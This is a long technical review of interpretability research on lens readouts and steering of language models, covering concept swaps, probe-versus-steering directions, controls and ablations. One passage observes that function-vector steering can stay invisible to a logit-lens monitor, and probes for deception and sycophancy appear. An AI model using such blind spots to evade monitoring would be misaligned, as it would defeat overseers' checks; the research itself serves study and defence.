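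Lindsey had earlier found some control beyond this, using concept vectors instead of a lens. Claude models represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, although both prompts contained it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. Statements such as "I often think about [word]" and their negations produced much smaller differences or none.

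In another suppression test, the J-lens showed "damn" when Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of suppression trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Anthropic's researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure. But the concept appeared in nearly every suppression trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with, and the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to failure.

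A question can also change what the lens shows without naming the content. The researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. The first asked for the next word, which was an adjective, and the second asked for the next word's part of speech. "Adjective" appeared in the J-lens at three positions of the passage after the second question and at none after the first, although the model supplied an adjective in both cases.

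### Whether an instruction changes more than the lens

If a model is told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript is Python, "python" might appear in the J-lens because the model now processes the code as Python. To test this, Anthropic's researchers compared the lens with a linear probe fitted on real examples of Python and other code. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property.

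The instruction usually raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but it left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. The model therefore seems to represent whether the text really has the property, even while the lens shows the property the model was told to imagine.

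The test has two weaknesses. First, the researchers had removed the probe's J-space part so that it wouldn't respond to the lens directions, which by itself makes some separation between the two measures likely. Second, the instruction to imagine Python contains the word "Python". Simply mentioning a word raises it considerably in the lens, so the result may reflect the mention more than the imagining. A prompt that mentioned Python without asking the model to imagine anything would help distinguish these effects.

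The measures also disagreed in the other direction, which a mention can't explain. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't represented the property it names.

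## Tests of whether the readout's directions can steer the model

Steering tests check whether replacing one lens vector with another changes the model's answers as predicted. If the lens vector for "China" represents China to the rest of the model, replacing the vector for "France" with it should change the capital, language and continent the model gives.

### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h:

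h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α moves it away from the concept. Projecting the concept out subtracts however much of v the activation contains:

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

The result has an inner product of zero with v.

A swap involves two concepts, a source s that the model represents and a target t that replaces it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and computed

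c = V⁺h

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the two weights c that bring the weighted sum of the vectors closest to h, and σ swaps these weights. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 0.5, 2). The source and target weights are c = (3, 0.5), so exchanging them adds (−2.5, 2.5) to c. With α = 1, the activation becomes (0.5, 3, 2). With α = 2, it becomes (−2, 5.5, 2), which goes beyond an exchange because the source weight is now negative and the target weight is nearly twice the original source weight.

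Real lens vectors overlap, so the method needs the pseudoinverse. If v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 0), the inner products with h are 3 and 1.8, even though h is just 3v_s. The pseudoinverse gives the weights 3 and 0, and swapping them turns h into 3v_t = (1.8, 2.4).

### One swap, several questions

Anthropic's researchers used swaps to test whether one lens vector works for many different questions. They made the same swap, "France" for "China", at every token position across a band of middle layers, on prompts including "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

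The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category. Each category had four concepts, which form 12 ordered pairs, and trying each of the 16 questions with all 12 pairs made 192 trials. A trial succeeded if the correct answer for the new concept became the model's top choice. This happened in 76 trials at single strength and 101 at double strength.

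Success varied widely by category. At single strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number relations. It worked in 34 of 96 trials for months and animals combined, more often for months. In most failures the model kept its original answer, but the new concept's answer often appeared further down its list of candidate answers. The swap had apparently pushed the output in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling its strength helped.

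Steering success depended on how strongly the source concept was present before the intervention. The researchers measured this "workspace loading" as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector in an unmodified run. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

This relationship follows partly from the algebra. A swap changes h by α(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), so a weakly present source produces a small edit. In the first example, an activation of (0.6, 0.5, 2) would change only to (0.5, 0.6, 2). Making every edit the same size would help show whether weakly loaded concepts are harder to steer or just receive smaller edits.

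Anthropic's researchers offer two explanations for the failures on numbers. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may not match the lens vectors of the number tokens. Number vectors do steer the model in some tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 had to report the length of a line, replacing the lens vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

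The researchers see the successes on countries as evidence of a shared format, in which separate circuits for capitals and languages use the same "China" vector. Alternatively, the vector may raise the scores of everything associated with China, including "Beijing" and "Chinese", while the question narrows the choice to a capital or a language. Swaps of hidden reasoning steps are evidence against this alternative, because they take effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers.

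Steering with names that span several tokens requires the template lens. The model's original output correctly identified the composer of *Swan Lake* as Russian. Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the output to German. The J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" could not produce this change.

### Lens vectors in other models

Murphy and Brostow steered open models towards single words by adding a word's lens vector, scaled to the length of a typical activation, at most of the token positions in a text. The definition of a lens vector guarantees only an average effect for tiny changes, and these changes were far larger.

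The lens vectors also predict side effects. Steering towards word s should change the score of another word t in proportion to

v_t · v_s / ‖v_s‖

so a push towards "dog" should also raise words whose lens vectors point in a similar direction.

Lens vectors can steer a different model. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation that matched the word vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, which processes only text, to those of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. They left Llama's "elephant" and "dog" vectors out of the fitting. When they rotated the difference between these two vectors and added it to Qwen's representation of a photo of a dog, Qwen identified the animal as an elephant. In their image tests, the vector changed only the part of the picture where they added it. Between language models, a rotation had 92% of the steering effect of a linear map that could also stretch the vectors.

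*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports similar success in models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Swaps and injections changed the models' answers as predicted, but only after the researchers changed the lens's target. The obvious counterpart of the standard recipe, a lens aimed at the final state of the whole loop, did not give usable readouts.

### Directions that read well but steer badly

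Linear probes have a weaker steering record than lens vectors because the direction that best detects a property can differ from the direction in which activations change with that property. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by (2, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25. If both groups follow a bell curve, dividing each difference by its variance gives the best linear detector, (0.5, 4). It depends mostly on the second coordinate, which is less noisy. But adding this vector to an activation changes the second coordinate eight times as much as the first, whereas the averages for true and false statements differ twice as much in the first.

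Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives a direction close to the detector, and a very large λ gives the plain mean difference. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction between the two, (0.4, 0.8). To compare the directions, the researchers set the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

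The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Across ten depths, the same held in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

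The template lens uses almost the same formula as the detector, yet its vectors steer about as well as J-lens vectors on single-token concepts. Comparing template lens vectors with plain mean differences at equal side effects would show whether the covariance correction weakens steering. J-lens vectors come from derivatives of the output, so results about probes don't apply to them directly.

Conflicts between instructions are an extreme case of the gap. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt that asked for one format, such as JSON, and a user message that asked for another. The model followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted which instruction would win with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the conflict type and wording style.

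The direction that best separated the outcomes barely steered the model. On four of the conflicts, it raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes, one per conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, this average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached 11% to 26%. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict, much as the J-lens cancels what is specific to each prompt. Even so, compliance stayed close to zero in two of the eight test conditions.

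*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic-regression probes with mean differences for three concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the concept better on new kinds of text, and the mean difference steered better. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over the whole reply may have diluted the mean-difference direction.

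Their results also depended on how they measured steering. In one test, the model judged whether a transcript showed the concept. In the other, a second model rated the text that the steered model wrote. For high-stakes situations in real conversations, steering changed how the model classified a conversation but had little effect on what it wrote. It moved the first measure by more than the natural gap between the two groups, but raised the rating of the generated text only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

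*Representation Without Control* found that steering had even less effect on a model's choices. In economics, the realization effect is the tendency to take different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Gemma 3 4B had a direction that separated open from settled outcomes, including on new prompts. Steering along it left the median wager and the median risk choice unchanged at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly with steering towards either "settled" or "open", whereas a direction that controlled risk-taking should move it in opposite directions.

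Despite this result, the direction may still be a good representation of whether a loss is settled, because the model may not use this information to decide how much to bet. The unsteered model didn't reproduce the human effect either, and in matched pairs of prompts, the strength of the direction didn't predict the wager.

Steering with probes for whether an answer is correct has given mixed results. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while it answered questions about common misconceptions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest negative setting and 52% at the strongest positive one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction or training an adapter, and none consistently improved answers to new questions, though those evaluations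 were small. Steering may also work better on misconceptions, where the model often has the right answer available, than on questions it can't solve.

Features from sparse autoencoders can also detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched more than 131,000 features for ones that matched a given concept. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for telling the concept apart from similar ones, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31.5, while the experts' features scored 57.8.

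### Directions that steer well but read as nonsense

A function vector makes a model perform a task without examples. To build one for the past tense, a researcher runs the model on prompts with correct examples ("walk" → "walked") and on prompts with incorrect ones, then subtracts the average activations for the incorrect prompts from those for the correct prompts. Adding the difference to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model produce the past tense.

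In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. For tasks such as past tense, plurals and translation into Spanish, some vectors steered with more than 90% accuracy. But when Nadaf applied the unembedding to these vectors, the top tokens were unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Nadaf concludes that the vectors represent instructions for a computation instead of answers.

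Nadaf also checked whether the logit lens could find the correct answer in an unsteered run. Success meant at least 10% accuracy for steering, and the right token in the lens's top ten for at least 10% of examples:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

Both methods met a low threshold in most of the 72 cases. The most striking exception was naming capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy but the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

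Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, but the lens had to show the right token at one position. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's next-token prediction. If the answer is missing there but appears in the continuation, the model must have produced it a few tokens later. The steering test was especially lenient for naming a word's first letter, because a single letter can easily occur in the text by chance.

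Models also differed in what the logit lens showed after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, a function vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens's accuracy from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, the cases that had been unreadable before steering stayed almost unreadable, so someone monitoring those models with a logit lens could miss the intervention. The J-lens might not help, because the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8 of 32, and J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 are noisy that early.

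### When a readable answer predicts steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that steering works where the logit lens can decode the answer. For each concept, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. The highest rate at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers in five models, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91.

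The measure also identified the right layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa tried to steer prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, where the lens never ranked the answer first, had no effect. A trained probe's accuracy would have been a poor guide to which layer to steer, because it was above 93% at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

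These correlations are partly due to concepts that could be neither read nor steered. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. The relationship also seems to depend on the controlled design, since it was not significant in five more varied groups of questions. Some readable concepts were also hard to steer. The lens read gender correctly half the time, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only about one percentage point. Billa attributes this to the word's starting probability of about 40%, though that left plenty of room for an increase.

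Billa and Nadaf both used mean differences, and they tested some of the same models on similar tasks. Their directions came from different comparisons, however. Billa subtracted prompts with one answer from prompts with another, so the direction favoured a particular word. Nadaf subtracted incorrect demonstrations of a task from correct ones, so the direction had to work for many different answers. The layers at which they worked fit this difference:

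| Source | What the direction represents | Layers where steering worked | What the lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | A task, such as forming the past tense | Early | Unrelated fragments |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | The subject of a question, such as China | Middle | The subject's name |
| Billa | An answer, such as "Paris" | Late | The answer |

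A task direction needs many later layers to turn it into an answer, while an answer direction works best close to the output. On this account, a lens's ability to read an answer predicts whether a researcher can steer that answer directly, but not whether an instruction in an earlier layer will change the output. Steering with both kinds of direction at the same layers, with the same scoring, would test this explanation.

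The best layer for reading can also come after the best layers for steering. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes situations best at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steered both best at layers 6 to 10. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in multimodal models. The results also varied by model. Steering towards joy worked in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal but had no clear effect in MiniCPM-o.

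### Controls for a steering claim

Any large enough change to an activation will alter the output, so a steering result needs to be compared with changes of the same size in random directions. In Cho and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, steering along the correctness direction moved the error rate by 9.1 percentage points across the range. A random direction moved it by −0.8 points, and a direction perpendicular to the correctness direction moved it by −0.3. These two controls are nearly the same, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one.

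Random directions are also a weak control. Shafran and Geva found that later layers are sensitive to only about 1% of directions, so a random push may have little effect because later layers don't respond to it. The vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control, and the vector for a concept from the same category is stricter still. Anthropic's researchers used a same-category control when they removed the lens vector for a country that a prompt implied but the model had to avoid naming. The model then named the country more often. An edit of equal size to another country's vector had a much smaller effect.

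Steering in both directions is also a useful check, since reversing the sign of a direction that really controls a behaviour should usually reverse its effect. This test is limited when the model already lacks the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio steered only examples without the target behaviour, and steering in the negative direction had no consistent effect.

Researchers also need to report the strength of the push in comparable units. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured it relative to the median length of the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At strengths above 1.0, adding an honesty direction often made the model incoherent on unrelated prompts. Murphy and Brostow used a strength of 1.0 in their word tests, which measured only the next token, not whether the model could still write a sensible paragraph.

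A steering score can rise because the model's output has broken down. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions, one probe appeared to double compliance with the system prompt to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, so they excluded broken text from their main results. Tan and colleagues had a judge rate the presence of the target concept and separately flag degenerate text.

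Broken formatting can distort numerical results too. In the wager experiment, the model had to return exactly two integers, and steering sometimes made it leave one out or add others. At a steering strength of −50, 106 of 216 answers to prompts from one source had the wrong format. The median change was still zero when the analysis included only answers with exactly two integers.

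## Tests of whether the model uses what the readout names

A direction can steer a model well even if the model doesn't rely on it when nobody interferes. Suppose a model has memorised that questions about webs and legs have the answer 8, and never works out that the animal is a spider. Writing "ant" into its activations might still change the answer to 6, because later layers can then look up how many legs an ant has, a step the model doesn't normally use for these questions.

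An edit may also succeed because the model was unsure of its answer. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, looked for the smallest push along a J-lens vector that changes an answer. They pushed the activations towards or away from the word that most often ranked first in the J-lens over the last ten layers. Across three open models and five sets of questions, wrong answers changed under smaller pushes than correct ones. On one set of factual questions, the push that changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer averaged 13% of the activation's length for correct answers and 4% for wrong ones. The size of the push could help detect errors, but an answer that changes easily is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

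Tests of whether the model uses what the readout names therefore need narrower predictions. If an answer depends on a hidden step, replacing that step should change the answer to the one that follows from the replacement. The edit should have this effect only at layers where the model has worked out the step but hasn't yet used it, and removing the step should make the answer worse.

### Replacing a hidden step

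Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer for the animal's number of legs from 8 to 6, as expected if the model identifies the animal first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the same kind of swap to hidden steps that involve planning, translation and decisions.

Sonnet 4.5 completed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with a second line that ended in "the coming fight". The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of that second line, before its first word. After Anthropic's researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, which suggests that the model chooses earlier words to fit the planned one. But "morning" and "light" are closely associated, so the vector for "light" may have raised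 the score of "morning" directly.

For the Chinese question about the opposite of 小 ("small"), the researchers replaced the directions that the lens labels "big" and "bigger" with those it labels "long" and "longer". The answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). Directions with English labels therefore affect a Chinese answer, though they may represent size and length in a form specific to neither language.

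The decision prompt gave the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. Exchanging these vectors between the two prompts flipped the answer in both directions. Although a damaging edit could flip an answer by luck when there are only two possible letters, the exchanged vectors represented strategies, so the model still had to combine "switch" with its last choice to answer B.

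The researchers ran a larger test on 50 factual prompts, each with one known hidden step, and picked the replacement at random from the same category. A trial succeeded if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A lens vector may be a poor match for the model's own direction for a concept, so a failure doesn't show that the model skipped the hidden step.

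Swapping hidden steps worked far less well in Huginn-0125, a small open model that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the swaps succeeded in only 5 of 90 trials. On at least one riddle, Huginn seems never to have taken the hidden step. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, it answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its J-lens at any depth. Ouro-2.6B, another looped model, correctly answered the Italian lira, and "Italy" became more prominent in its J-lens with each loop.

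Edits also work on longer chains of reasoning. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gave 40 questions to models that process images. Each question led from a picture of a flag to a country, then to its capital, then to a fact about that capital. Editing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and editing the capital as well gave better control. The edits excluded the words of the final answer.

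A swap can also show that a readout names a concept too narrowly. *JLence*, a small reproduction of the J-lens experiments on open models, replaced "France" with "China" and then tried the same edit on a question about Germany, where it should have had no effect. The answer remained Berlin in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Gemma-2-9b-it the answer changed to Beijing about as readily as it did for France. The "France" vector in Gemma-2-9b-it apparently represents something closer to "European country".

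### Whether the vector already contains the answer

The vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then insert the new answer directly, and the later layers would only have to pass it on.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, separate these possibilities in small networks made of communicating modules. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. When the question is where the football is, the first module might send the holder's name, and the second would then look up that person's location in its own memory. The first module's message might instead already contain the location, which the second would only forward. He and Wu call the first case recombination and the second relay. Cutting the connection ruins the answer in both cases, so that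 test can't distinguish them.

In this test, the researchers run the network on one input but insert a message from a second. In the first input, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The network answers "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if it relays the answer from the message, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

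The three-answer test correctly distinguished relaying from recombining in all 4,096 trials on networks built to do one or the other. In a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules could communicate only through a shared channel, 97% of the inserted messages produced the answer expected from recombination. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same result for two other models that differed only in their training data, but the three-answer test showed that one relayed and the other recombined.

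The spider swap can't show whether later layers look up how many legs an ant has or the "ant" vector already contains the 6, because both produce the answer 6. To test this, Anthropic's researchers swapped either the hidden step or the answer at different ranges of layers and compared the depths at which each swap took effect. If the hidden step's vector worked only through an answer it contained, both swaps should start working at the same depth. In successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, the hidden-step swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. At those depths, swapping in "ant" could change the answer but swapping in "6" could not, so the model had not yet done the lookup.

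The timing is also evidence against a looser version of the objection, in which the lens vectors for "France" and "Paris" are both mostly a general French direction. Swapping either word would then move that shared direction, and both swaps should work at similar depths. But the comparison assumes that the lens vectors are as accurate for the answer as for the hidden step. If the vector for "6" is less accurate in earlier layers, its swap would also start working later.

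### Changing one step of a calculation

Arithmetic allows a test closer to He and Wu's, because the same number leads to different answers depending on which step it replaces. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the hidden intermediate results are 21 and 42. If the later layers calculate with these numbers, replacing 21 with 63 should change the answer to 133, while replacing 42 with 63 should change it to 70.

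To decide what to swap, Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph for Sonnet 4.5, a diagram of how strongly the lens vectors at one layer influence those at the next. It contained 21, 42 and 49 in that order, along with "doubled", which fed into 42. They then made these swaps:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
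| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| The operand 7 → another number | 42 + the new number | Implied answer rises but doesn't come first |
| The operand 4 or 17 → another number | A different first sum | Almost none |

If the "63" vector had only carried an associated answer, it would have given the same result in both places. "Doubled" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the model seems to have merged "×" and "2" into a single doubling operation before applying it.

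A second experiment, on Opus 4.5, used no lens vectors. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts in which a hidden step had one value, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. Changing 21 this way altered the answer only at about 71% of depth, and changing 42 worked at about 79%. Changing the final result worked only in the last few layers. Each number first reached the top of the J-lens at these same depths. The edit for 21 had no effect at later layers, so it couldn't have worked by carrying the answer with it. The experiment also addresses the concern that the timing control depends on inaccurate number vectors.

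In the steering tests, by contrast, all 48 swaps of number words failed at single strength. The numbers in those tests appeared in the prompt, whereas here the model had worked the number out. The failures on 4 and 17 fit this pattern. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space and that only its result enters. Even in this example, most of the influence on the output ran through parts of the activations that the lens doesn't name.

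### A concept vector made without the lens

The swaps don't show whether any direction related to a concept would work as well as its lens vector. Anthropic's researchers tested this on 90 two-step prompts, using vectors made from activations alone. For each hidden concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Because the questions varied, no single answer was consistently paired with the concept.

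Gradient pursuit split each vector into a J-space part, made of 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance. The researchers then repeated the swap with each part:

| What the researchers swapped | Implied answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

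In the similar experiment on naming a chosen item, the remainder was likely to fail because the split removed the directions that promote the concept's name. This is less of a concern here because the answer is a different word from the concept, so holding the coordinates of "China" fixed doesn't directly fix the score of "Beijing".

The remainder still redirected more than a quarter of the answers, so it contains information that the model can use. The drop to 6% suggests that later layers compute the new concept from the remainder and write it to the lens directions, and that most of the effect passes through those directions. But the fixed coordinates kept the values of the original concept, which may have continued to support the original answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from competition between the two concepts rather than from blocking the effect's path through the lens directions.

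### Comparing the lenses by their effects

Anthropic's researchers also compared the three lenses by removing each one's vector for the hidden step and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens vector changed them about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Swaps along J-lens vectors also produced the implied answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three Claude models.

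The removal test favours the J-lens, whose vectors come from derivatives of the output and so tend to point in directions the output is sensitive to. The swap result is better evidence because a successful swap must produce a specific answer, not just a large change in the output. The logit lens can still be useful for this purpose. Li and colleagues had earlier used it to find the hidden entity in multi-step questions, and they redirected the answers by editing along the directions it gave.

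*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) separately tested the two parts of a swap, removing the old concept and adding the new one, on fill-in-the-blank prompts in five models. With concept vectors derived from the J-lens, the full swap succeeded in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model. Addition alone succeeded in 7% to 55%. Removal alone succeeded in under 2%, though it could hardly have produced the new answer. In four of the five models, addition alone had more than half the full swap's success rate. Much of a swap's success therefore comes from adding the new concept, which ordinary steering also does.

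The template lens succeeded in only 1% to 10% of these trials. In Anthropic's tests, it had swapped single-token concepts about as well as the J-lens, so how well its vectors work may depend more on the model or on how researchers build them.

### A visible word may be idle

When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers about a passage's language but kept writing the passage in Spanish. Its answers to other questions that depended on the language also changed, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" for the word for "hello" and from the peseta to the franc for the currency before the euro.

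The researchers also asked the model whether a passage switched languages partway through. When they inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, the model answered yes both with and without the edit. If it had relied on the edited word to identify the language of the surrounding text, the French sentence should no longer have stood out. Across eight passages, the edit hardly affected this judgement, although the language's name appeared in the J-lens about as often as when the model answered direct questions about the language. A word can therefore appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand.

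However, the researchers edited only the question's tokens. The activations at the passage's tokens still contained "Spanish", and attention could have carried that content to the continuation. The result therefore shows only that the continuation did not depend on "Spanish" at the question's tokens. *JLence*, a reproduction, got a different result with its own version of the edit. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the swap changed both the answer about the language and the continuation, which became fluent French. *JLence* attributes the discrepancy to the models' size, though differences in how it made the edit could also contribute.

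A failed edit is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a piece of content. He and Wu trained networks with a second route between the modules. Switching off the shared channel then did little harm, but inserting a message from another input still changed the answer, so the networks used the channel but could also work without it. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, removing one direction had no effect in one experiment, but removing ten did. Ouro also tends to rebuild an erased concept in each loop, so an edit has to continue through all the remaining loops to last.

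### A missing word does not show missing information

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to keep track of how long each line is. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 such passages and varied what it had to do with the count:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Effect of swapping counts in the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break stays in the same place |
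| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At still more positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The table describes one passage, and the pattern held over eleven passages. When the model continued the text, it broke lines at about the right place, so it must have represented their length in some form, but the lens did not show it. The length did appear in the lens when a question required the count. It appeared most often when the model had to work out the first letter of the number, even though it never wrote the number down.

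This swap covered every token position, so the model couldn't have taken the count from an unedited part of the passage. The line break didn't move, but that is roughly what the formula predicts, because a swap changes little when the original concept is barely present in the lens directions. The more informative result is that the model placed its line breaks correctly with no numbers in the lens.

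Spelling and grammar gave similar results. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the next word of a text in British spelling, it wrote "colour", although the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions in the J-lens. The name appeared at several positions in the same text when the model was asked which dialect the author used.

An empty readout can mean that the model lacks the information, or that it has the information in a form the lens doesn't display. For example, a linear probe might detect line length where the J-lens doesn't.

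### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The role of a word can also change with depth. Anthropic's researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country described or a different one. For the 63 items on which the model succeeded at both tasks, they removed the lens vector for the implied concept at different depths.

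| Layers where the vector was missing | Asked to name the concept | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38% to 54% of depth | Almost no change | Names it about five times as often |
| 75% to 92% of depth | Names it less often | Names it even less often than before |

The late-layer results are consistent with "France" representing an intention to say "France". In the earlier layers, the model needs the same vector to avoid saying the word. General damage doesn't explain this, because the same-category control has a much weaker effect.

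If "France" appears in the earlier layers, the model may be about to output it or preparing to avoid it. The experiment also shows why a removal that has no effect on one task is weak evidence about a concept's role. If the naming task had been the only test, the early "France" vector would have seemed unused.

### Removing the strongest lens directions

The experiments so far edited one or two chosen concepts. To find out which abilities depend on lens content in general, Anthropic's researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token position, over a band of layers. They left in the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply block the model's answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

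Heavy removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, predictions changed much less. Where they did change, the original prediction often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The edited model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic.

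The researchers then ran fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5 and used the smaller Haiku 4.5, without any edit, for comparison:

| Result of removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no loss, even with heavy removal | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying answers from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Falls well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia without answer options (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
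| Depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) |

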